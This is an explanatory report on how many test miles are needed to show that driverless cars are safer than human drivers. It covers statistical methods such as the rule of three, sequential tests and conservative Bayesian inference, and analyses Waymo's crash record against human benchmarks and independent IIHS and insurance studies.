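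The table gives their answers at 95% confidence. The third row also requires 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, which comes to 21.9 million miles a year.

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is below the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
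| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

These figures are from the RAND report and also appear in the journal version, *Driving to safety* (2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars, and would also need other methods.

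The mileages in the first row depend on the chosen confidence level. For the death rate, the required mileage rises to 422 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes accept for components, according to Kalra and Paddock.

The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, objects to the assumption of 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving one hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair criticism of the 400-year figure, but the number of miles stays the same, and most of those cars would be on the road before anyone knew their fatal crash rate.

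A second problem is that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths instead of crashes. This makes little difference, since NHTSA counted 39,254 deaths in 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024, or 1.08 per crash. Whether one counts crashes or the vehicles in them matters more. The US National Safety Council (NSC) lists 55,620 vehicles in those fatal crashes, or 1.69 per 100 million miles. With that benchmark, the required crash-free distance is 177 million miles instead of 275 million.

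The number of miles required also depends on the human death rate, which was 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021 according to TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). By the rule of three, showing a death rate as low as that of human drivers in 2021 would take 217 million miles without a death, and the 2025 rate would require 272 million. Kalra and Paddock describe their mileages as optimistic because any measured benchmark is uncertain.

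### Large and small improvements

The required distance depends mostly on how much safer the policy is than human drivers. Let M be the average number of crashes human drivers would have over the test distance. A policy that cuts the crash rate by a fraction A would have (1 − A)M crashes on average.

Suppose the tester allows a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the policy safer than human drivers. The policy then passes if it has fewer than M − 1.645√M crashes. For large counts, the Poisson distribution is close to normal, so a policy no better than human drivers would fall below this threshold about 5% of the time.

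For 80% power, the safer policy has to get below the passing score 80% of the time. Its average therefore has to be 0.842 of its own standard deviations below that score:

(1 − A)M + 0.842√((1 − A)M) = M − 1.645√M

Solving for M gives

M = [(1.645 + 0.842√(1 − A)) / A]²

For a 20% reduction, M = [(1.645 + 0.753) / 0.2]² = 144. For an 80% reduction, M = [(1.645 + 0.377) / 0.8]² = 6.4.

The normal approximation is rough for small counts, so the second result needs an exact check. Over a distance in which human drivers average 6.3 crashes, they would have two or fewer 5% of the time, so the tester can allow two. The safer policy averages 1.26 crashes over that distance and passes 87% of the time. A shorter test with M = 4.7 allows only one crash and has 75% power, just short of the target, so the exact requirement is 6.3. For the 20% reduction, the exact calculation gives about 141, close to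 the 144 from the formula.

The next table converts these numbers into miles, using the 2022 rates of crashed vehicles on surface streets. Showing a 50% reduction takes enough miles that human drivers would be expected to have about 20 crashes.

| Severity | 80% reduction | 50% reduction | 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.5 million miles | 4.9 million | 35 million |
| Any reported injury | 5.2 million | 17 million | 119 million |
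| Suspected serious injury or death | 57 million | 180 million | 1.3 billion |
| Death | 350 million | 1.1 billion | 8.0 billion |

A fleet can therefore demonstrate a large reduction in injury crashes long before it can estimate its death rate precisely. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That is right for deaths but too strong for injury crashes. Human drivers would have about 12 reported injury crashes in 10 million miles, which is enough to detect a reduction of two thirds.

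Kalra and Paddock's mileage for showing a 20% improvement is somewhat too low. Their formula uses the scatter at the safer policy's crash rate throughout, but the passing score should depend on the scatter at the human rate. As a result, the formula gives M = 124 instead of 144. At the human death rate they use, correcting this raises the distance from 11.3 billion miles to 13.2 billion.

The error matters more for large improvements. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives M = 1.9 for an 80% reduction, which is less than even a crash-free test requires. A policy no better than human drivers would complete a test that short without a crash 14% of the time. Kalra and Paddock say that their approximation is meant for more than 30 expected failures, but their graph extends to improvements of 90%.

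A regulator could also reduce the required distance by accepting a weaker conclusion. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which only has to show that a policy is not much worse than human drivers. Suppose the permitted limit is 20% above the human crash rate and the policy's actual rate is 20% below the human rate. The policy's rate is then a third below the limit, and the test needs a distance over which human drivers would have 41 crashes, compared with 144 for a test of whether the policy is better than human drivers. For fatal crashes, that is 2.3 billion miles instead of 8.0 billion.

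### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades earlier with software for aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time between failures would be 10 billion hours. Even if 10,000 copies ran day and night, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

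One failure is also too few to judge the system by. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long a test must run to distinguish this computer from one that fails ten times as often. For a 5% chance of rejecting the good computer and about a 1% chance of accepting the bad one, the test must run until the third failure. With 10,000 copies of the good computer running at once, that takes an average of 342 years.

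Human drivers' fatal crash rate is much easier to test for than the failure rate that Butler and Finelli's flight computer had to meet. At 25 mph, 0.018 fatal crashes per million miles is about one per 2.2 million hours, or 4,500 times the flight computer's rate. A large enough fleet can drive the necessary hours.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether a program's past improvement could replace the final test. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. According to a fitted curve, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug caused failures less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

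Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a period without failures. Applied to driving, suppose that the observer initially considers all crash rates equally plausible. After n crash-free miles, the probability density of a rate r is n × e^(−rn). The chance of driving another m miles without a crash is the average of e^(−rm) over those rates:

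∫ n × e^(−rn) × e^(−rm) dr = n / (n + m)

When m equals n, the chance is one half, so a policy that has driven 166 million miles without a fatal crash has an even chance of driving the next 166 million without one. This is a much weaker claim than "95% confidence" suggests, although human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

Real debugging data show the same diminishing returns. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, programmers fixed a bug after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new estimate. The common faults had appeared first, as they do when driving policies are trained.

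### What else is known about the car

These calculations use only the number of miles and the number of crashes. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, objects that they ignore the connection between severe and minor crashes. A car that is much better than human drivers at avoiding minor crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, so its record on minor crashes is evidence about its fatal crash rate long before it has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

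The objection is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of fatal to minor crashes. For human drivers, about 15 vehicles are in fatal crashes for every 1,000 in crashes with a reported injury. A policy that cuts injury crashes by 80% also cuts fatal crashes by 80% if it keeps that ratio, but it doesn't cut fatal crashes at all if its injury crashes are five times as likely to be fatal as human drivers' are.

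The ratio could well differ, since the mix of severities changed sharply between the two self-play policies compared earlier. A fivefold difference seems unlikely for a policy that drives cautiously, but ruling it out from crash records alone would require quite a few fatal crashes.

Developers also have evidence besides test miles, such as how they built the car and how earlier versions performed. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a good track record justifies. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%. This evidence is useful, but it leaves an 8% chance of failure and assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. Bayesian methods can combine such evidence with test miles, but the result then depends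 partly on the assumptions.

### Miles of different difficulty

Driverless Future also objects that the calculation treats all miles as equal. About a quarter of US driving in 2015 was on interstate highways, but about 12% of fatal crashes happened there. An average interstate mile therefore had about half the fatal crash risk of an average US mile (0.12/0.25 = 0.48).

A developer could benefit from this, deliberately or not. Suppose a policy that is exactly as dangerous as human drivers on every type of road takes the crash-free test only on interstates. If the benchmark is the average for all roads, the expected number of fatal crashes during the test is 3.0 × 0.48 = 1.44 instead of 3.0, so the policy passes 24% of the time instead of 5%.

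With the correct benchmark for interstates, the false-positive rate returns to 5%, but the test needs 2.1 times as many miles. Accounting for this objection can therefore raise or lower the required distance. Crashes happen more often on harder roads, so testing there gives a result sooner, but the result applies only to those roads.

Kalra and Paddock add in the journal version that test miles have to match the mix of conditions in which people drive. If 10% of human driving is in snow, 10% of the test miles should be too.

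Driverless Future suggests counting hours or intersections instead of miles. Intersections might predict risk better in a city, but a fair comparison would require the number of intersections human drivers pass through per crash, which crash statistics rarely include.

### Looking at the results early

The calculations so far assume that the tester fixes the distance in advance and judges the result once. In practice, developers see crashes as they happen and are tempted to stop testing when the results look good, or to continue when they don't. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that extending a standard test after a failure raises the chance of a false positive above the test's stated level.

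A worked example shows by how much. A tester plans 166 million miles without a fatal crash, but one happens. The one-sided limit for one crash is 4.74, so the tester extends the test to 264 million miles and accepts the policy if no second crash follows. For a policy no safer than human drivers, the chance of passing is now the sum of two cases:

- It has no crash in the first 166 million miles, with probability 5.0%.
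- It has exactly one crash in that distance and none in the extension, with probability 15.0% × 17.4% = 2.6%.

The true false-positive rate is 7.6%. It rises to 10.8% if the tester also allows a second and a third extension, to 350 and 431 million miles. With no limit on extensions, even a policy no safer than human drivers would eventually pass, though possibly only after a very long distance.

A sequential test avoids this problem by building the repeated looks into the passing rule. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. The tester keeps a running score, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record so far if the policy is safer by a chosen amount, divided by its probability if the policy only matches human drivers. With a human crash rate of h and a hypothetical reduction of 80%, the score after n miles and k crashes is

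score = 0.2^k × e^(0.8hn)

The score starts at 1, grows with every crash-free mile and falls by 80% at each crash. If the policy is no safer than human drivers, the score stays level or falls on average, like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair or losing game. The gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, because with a higher chance, a gambler who stopped at $20 would end with more than $1 on average. A tester who accepts the policy when its score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, however often they check the score.

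For fatal crashes, a crash-free policy reaches the threshold of 20 after 208 million miles, compared with 166 million in the fixed test. The sequential test needs the extra 42 million miles because it allows the results to be checked at any time. Each fatal crash adds 112 million miles to the requirement. A policy that is 80% safer than human drivers finishes without a fatal crash 47% of the time and needs 348 million miles on average. A fixed test of about that length has 87% power, whereas the sequential test eventually passes every such policy.

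If the policy reduces the crash rate by only 50%, a score designed for an 80% reduction has no upward trend, and the test may never end. A score designed for a 50% reduction would work, but it requires at least 333 million miles. Wald's version also has a lower limit at which the tester gives up, so a bad policy's test ends sooner.

The guarantee applies to one policy with one score. If a developer runs separate tests on 20 checkpoints, all no safer than human drivers, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Raising the passing score from 20 to 400 brings that chance back to 5% or less, but doubles the crash-free distance needed for each checkpoint to 416 million miles.

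## What do the road records of driverless fleets show?

Waymo's cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on comparable city streets. Neither chance nor any known flaw in the comparison can explain a gap that large. The cars haven't yet driven enough miles to judge their rate of fatal crashes. Other operators publish too little about their mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate.

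### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo updates its safety data page every three months. The latest release, which Waymo (2026) announced in September, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles, Waymo's term for miles on public roads with no human driver in the car. About 92 million of them were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

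The page mostly gives rates and percentages, but the totals can be calculated. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%. The expected number for human drivers is therefore 55 / 0.9482 = 58, and Waymo's actual number is 58 − 55 = 3. The same calculation works for the other categories.

| Severity | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
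|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. The intervals come from exact Poisson limits and treat the benchmark as known. Ignoring the benchmark's sampling error is reasonable because the human data cover billions of miles, but more miles would not remove errors in how the benchmark was built.

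The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

Waymo's injury crashes are also less often severe. Three of the 183 (1.6%) involved a serious injury or death, compared with 58 of 1,024 (5.7%) for human drivers. The 1.6% is based on only three crashes, but even the upper end of its interval, 4.8%, is below the human figure. Estimating Waymo's fatal crash rate from its minor crashes, using the human ratio between the two, would therefore tend to overstate the rate.

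### Why there is no separate figure for fatal crashes

Waymo counts deaths within the "serious injury or worse" category and says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare them separately. The arithmetic supports this. At the 2022 national rate for surface streets, 0.018 per million miles, human drivers would have about 4.9 fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet that was 80% safer would average about one over the same distance. It could have no more than one fatal crash to show an improvement at the usual one-sided 5% level, and it would have only a 74% chance of staying within that limit.

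At about 50 million miles per quarter, the fleet should reach the 350 million miles needed for 80% statistical power around the end of 2026. If its true reduction in fatal crashes is only 50%, it will need 1.1 billion miles for the same power.

Waymo cites a study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't include the kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

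### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets and counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes.

The next step adjusts for location, because riders mostly take robotaxis to dense neighbourhoods where human drivers crash more often. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and averages the cells' human crash rates, weighting each by the miles Waymo drove there.

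For injury crashes only, Waymo then divides the result by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. This raises the benchmark by 47%.

The location weighting introduced in October 2024 raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, and the benchmark for airbag crashes by 18%, according to Waymo's release notes (2025). If the 29% increase still holds, one can calculate what the current result would be without either adjustment.

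| Benchmark for injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.57 | 74% |
| Without the location weighting | 2.93 | 77% |
| Without either | 1.99 | 66% |

Both adjustments are well justified, so the last row is a pessimistic limit rather than a rival estimate. The correction for unreported crashes is the less certain of the two because it is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't apply it to airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those benchmarks probably understate how often humans have such crashes.

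For some other choices, nobody has published the size of the effect. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day. If its cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low.

The count of three serious crashes could also rise. Waymo takes severity from police reports, and if it can't get a report in time, it marks the severity as unknown. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

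Definitions have also changed. In 2024, after comments from outside readers, Waymo began to count reported injuries of unknown severity, and eight crashes moved into the injury category in that release. In 2025 it dropped its comparison for crashes with any property damage, because a change in the federal rules meant that operators had to report only some minor crashes, and no data on human drivers cover the same set.

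### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, avoided most of these adjustments. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared police-reported crashes with robotaxi crashes that a person would normally have reported.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports that operators had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, and removing them left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, incidents with the automation switched off, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a car driving over small debris. That left 736 incidents across all operators.

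The researchers read the operator's written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on the side. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the crashes where that didn't happen. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and included both groups in their count.

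Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers on surface streets in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60 to 75%. Its rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower.

The weak point is the researchers' judgement of each crash, which the published counts let us partly check. They coded 39 of Waymo's 64 crashes as "maybe", and leaving those out would raise the reduction from 68% to 88%. The difference from human drivers would disappear only if the researchers were wrong about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they coded "no", which is hard to believe.

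A less favourable check uses the operators' own notes, which record police involvement in 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes. There are so many "no" crashes that these shares imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 that Teoh and colleagues counted. They nonetheless take the shares as a sign that their method overcounts robotaxi crashes. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, Waymo would have about 83 such crashes, and its reduction would be 59%. However, police may come to a robotaxi crash when they wouldn't come for an ordinary car with the same damage.

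The study also helps explain Waymo's many front-to-rear crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, and a careful driver has limited control over such crashes. They happened 40% less often per mile than for human drivers, but the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

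### Why San Francisco and Austin look different

The results by city are much less uniform than the total.

| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.56) | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 (1.01 to 2.30) | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 (0.43 to 2.53) | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 (0.44 to 13.0) | 3.48 | +3% |

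The comparison for Austin rests on only two Waymo crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release for the study, puts Waymo's crash rate there 4% above the human rate (the paper has 3%). At Waymo's rate of 3.60 crashes per million miles, two crashes correspond to about 556,000 miles of driving. Human drivers would have had 1.93 crashes over that distance.

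One crash fewer would have put Waymo's crash rate in Austin 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. The interval for Waymo's rate runs from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Even a record with no crashes would not have established that Waymo was safer, because drivers of ordinary human skill would have had a 14% chance of covering the same distance without a crash.

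Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin. Its latest figures imply 11 injury crashes there, compared with 68 expected from human drivers.

The gap between the San Francisco estimates is less likely to be due to chance. Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, while IIHS found a 35% reduction in all police-reportable crashes. The estimates differ partly because California's police records miss many crashes with only property damage, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. For injury crashes in the IIHS data, the reduction was 76%, based on five Waymo crashes.

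Most of the remaining disagreement is about the human benchmark. IIHS estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.5. The other factor of 3.6 presumably comes mostly from geography, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy neighbourhoods it serves.

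Waymo's approach is closer to the right comparison, but a factor of 3.6 is a large adjustment to rely on. Comparing Waymo's current rate in San Francisco with the IIHS benchmark, corrected for unreported crashes, gives a reduction of 64%. The reduction therefore holds in that city, but its size depends heavily on the geographic adjustment.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a measure of crashes that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo's crash comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, but insurance claims partly reflect it, because a claim by another road user succeeds only if the insured driver is liable.

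Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has run two such studies with Waymo. According to Waymo's summary, the first, published in 2024, found 76% fewer property-damage claims over 3.8 million miles and no injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall.

The second study also compares Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which addresses the common objection that Waymo runs modern cars while the human benchmark includes old ones without automatic braking. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These percentages imply that drivers of the newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. If their injury crashes were also 20% rarer, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would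 be 78% instead of 82%.

Waymo employees co-wrote the first study, so it isn't fully independent. Insurers also rarely publish the data outsiders would need to repeat this work. Still, claims, police records and coded crash reports have different weaknesses, and all three show that Waymo has a much better safety record than the average driver.

### Has the fleet's crash rate fallen?

Each Waymo release gives totals since the service began, so subtracting one total from the next gives the number of crashes in between. Waymo's figures for September 2025 work out to 94 injury crashes in 127.2 million miles. The total was 122 for December and 156 for March 2026.

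The table leaves out Atlanta because the March release was the first to include it and added all of the city's earlier miles at once.

| Period | Million miles | Injury crashes | Rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 (0.60 to 0.90) | 4.0 | 81% |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.93) | 3.7 | 83% |
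| January to March 2026 | 44.5 | 29 | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.94) | 3.6 | 82% |
| April to June 2026 | 47.5 | 25 | 0.53 (0.34 to 0.78) | 3.0 | 82% |

The rate for the last three periods combined is 18% below that of the first, but the interval for that change runs from a 39% fall to a 10% rise, so the apparent fall could easily be due to chance.

Waymo's rate may have fallen simply because the fleet is driving on easier streets. The last two columns show that the human benchmark for the places where Waymo drives fell at about the same pace, and the reduction relative to human drivers barely changed. Most of the drop in Waymo's rate came from San Francisco, where the service has spread from the city into the wider Bay Area. Waymo recalculates the benchmark for each release, so the quarterly values are approximate.

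The total number of serious crashes was three in September 2025 and still three in June 2026, after another 144 million miles. This is only weak evidence that the rate fell. If the rate had never changed, the chance that all three crashes would happen in the first 127 million of 271 million miles would be (127/271)³, or about 10%. Some recent crashes may also be missing from the total because they are still waiting for a police report.

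Earlier data don't help, because there were few crashes and Waymo used a narrower definition of injury at the time. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for the first 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023. That rate is lower than in any later period, but it represents about three crashes, and the interval runs from 0.09 to 1.23.

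So we can't tell from these records whether Waymo's driving has improved since 2023, though they make it unlikely that it has become much worse as the fleet grew.

### What the record includes and leaves out

A Waymo car can ask a remote worker for advice in a confusing situation. The crash rate already includes the effect of this help, so whether such a car is really autonomous, as critics ask, hardly matters for the rate. But the record reflects the whole operation, including the company's decisions about where and when to drive, rather than the neural network alone. It also combines many versions of the software and several generations of cars.

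These figures don't cover freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, and IIHS excluded freeways too, so the figures don't show how the cars compare with human drivers at 65 mph. They also don't cover driving in snow, because it hardly ever snows in the cities studied.

A subtler problem is that a robotaxi on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 19% involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% when someone was in the car. If the 45% rate had applied to all 64, there would have been 29 such crashes instead of 21. Raising Waymo's current injury-crash rate by the same proportion would change its reduction compared with human drivers from 82% to about 75%.

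Waymo replies that putting fewer people at risk is a real benefit, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that deployed an airbag in the Waymo car itself occurred at a 95% lower rate than for human drivers.

The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, sleepy or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for estimating how a city's crash total would change if robotaxis replaced a typical mix of drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a tougher standard, and arguably the one a passenger has in mind when choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in simulations, but nobody can calculate a real crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

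### Other fleets

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. US rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, so other companies' crash rates can't be calculated from these reports alone.

The crash rate of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, depends heavily on the mileage used to calculate it. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes by its driverless cars, most of them in San Francisco, before it stopped driverless service in October 2023. Over 20 million miles, that would be 2.05 crashes per million miles, slightly below the rate for human drivers there, but over 10 million miles it would be 4.1, well above the human rate.

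Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 police-reportable crashes in the same data, none of them classed as driverless. When a supervisor is on board, the crash record depends on both the software and the supervisor. A low crash rate could mean that the software drives well or that the supervisor often steps in, and the crash reports alone aren't enough to tell which. The same problem affects privately owned, partly automated cars, whose drivers must watch the road all the time.

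The study period ended before Tesla started its robotaxi service in 2025, and the US reporting rules don't cover Baidu's fleet in China. Total mileage alone wouldn't allow a fair comparison for either company. Each would have to separate driverless from supervised miles, break both down by city and type of road, and report crashes under a definition that is also used for human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage of this kind from every US operator. They also want it to stop companies from blacking out entire crash descriptions, to record injuries on the scale police use, and to distinguish remote workers who steer the car from those who only give advice. Three researchers read every report by hand, covering 736 crashes, and they don't expect this to remain feasible with fleets growing so fast.

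## Can earlier evidence reduce the miles needed, and does it survive a software update?

Earlier evidence can cut the miles needed to about a quarter, but only if it showed before the test that the car was probably safe. The old release's miles still provide some evidence after a software update, but how much depends on how likely the update was to make the driving worse, and the old miles contain no information about that.

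### Adding earlier evidence to a crash count

Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what an assessor believes about the crash rate before the test. The test results turn it into a posterior, which describes what the assessor should believe afterwards. The usual prior for a crash rate r is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

r^(a−1) × e^(−br)

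Its mean is a/b, so it is worth about as much as a record of a crashes in b miles. The Poisson probability of k crashes in n miles is proportional to r^k × e^(−nr). Multiplying the two gives the posterior:

r^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+n)r)

The posterior is another gamma distribution, with a mean of (a + k)/(b + n). The assessor has added the test's k crashes and n miles to the imaginary crashes (a) and miles (b) in the prior.

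Suppose a car drives 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Human drivers have about one per 56 million miles. One assessor starts with a weak prior, equivalent to having observed one fatal crash in 56 million miles, and another with a strong prior, equivalent to one in 560 million.

| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate before the test, per million miles | 0.018 | 0.0018 |
| Mean rate after the test | 1/106 = 0.0094 | 1/610 = 0.0016 |
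| Chance of being safer than human drivers, before | 64% | 99.996% |
| Chance of being safer than human drivers, after | 85% | 99.998% |

The second assessor was practically certain before any miles were driven. When k is zero, the only crash in the estimate is the imaginary one from the prior, so the prior determines the answer. The prior matters less as real crashes accumulate. After 90 fatal crashes in 5 billion miles, the two estimates would differ by only 9%.

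The number of miles needed depends on the choice of prior even when the assessor claims to know nothing. A flat prior (a = 1, b = 0) treats all rates as equally plausible, and for a crash-free test it gives the same 166 million miles for fatal crashes as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5), another standard choice for this situation, gives 107 million.

### Assuming the worst prior

Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako and others at City, University of London, with Xingyu Zhao and other collaborators, argue that an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution. The evidence might support a statement such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this target", but infinitely many distributions fit that statement. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only such partial beliefs. It then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least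 confidence after the test.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. An assessor has confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal, ε, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit, p, such as the rate for human drivers.

For a crash-free test, the worst prior puts a probability of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. Of all the rates that meet the goal, ε is the least likely to produce a crash-free test. Of all the rates that break the limit, one just above p is the most likely to produce one, so it is the hardest to rule out. After n crash-free miles, the odds that the rate is below p are

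θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, so the test only has to multiply them by about 2.1. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply them by 171.

Zhao and colleagues set p to the RAND study's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε to one hundredth of that. RAND had calculated that 275 million miles without a death were needed. Zhao and colleagues calculated 69 million for an assessor who starts with 90% confidence and 476 million for one who starts with 10%. The table also shows the miles needed for an assessor who starts with 50%, and the confidence each assessor would have after 69 million miles.

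| Confidence before the test | Miles without a death for 95% confidence | Confidence after 69 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 19% |
| 50% | 273 million | 68% |
| 90% | 69 million | 95% |

The RAND mileage is therefore about right for someone who thinks the car is as likely to miss its goal as to meet it. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini likewise concludes from this work that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can justify before it.

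The goal itself matters much less. Being 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers seems very optimistic, but lowering the goal to an 80% reduction raises the requirement only from 69 million miles to 86 million.

The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety monitor that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They also suggest using the track record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records gives a confidence of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures, so reaching 90% takes eight earlier successes, more than any developer of driverless cars can show. The learned policy itself gives little support, because engineers can't check a large network line by line against a specification.

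### What the method can't do

No amount of crash-free driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about how far below the goal the crash rate might be.

A single death also greatly increases the miles needed. To show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, a flat prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.9 billion, even for an assessor who starts with 90% confidence. After a death, the worst prior assumes that a safe car would cause only one death per 10^15 miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible. Under that prior, one death is strong evidence that the car isn't safe.

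That lowest rate is a rough guess, and it strongly affects the result. Raising it to one death per 10^12 miles, which is still absurdly safe, reduces the requirement from 3.9 to 2.2 billion miles. The method therefore still relies on some arbitrary assumptions, but it makes them explicit.

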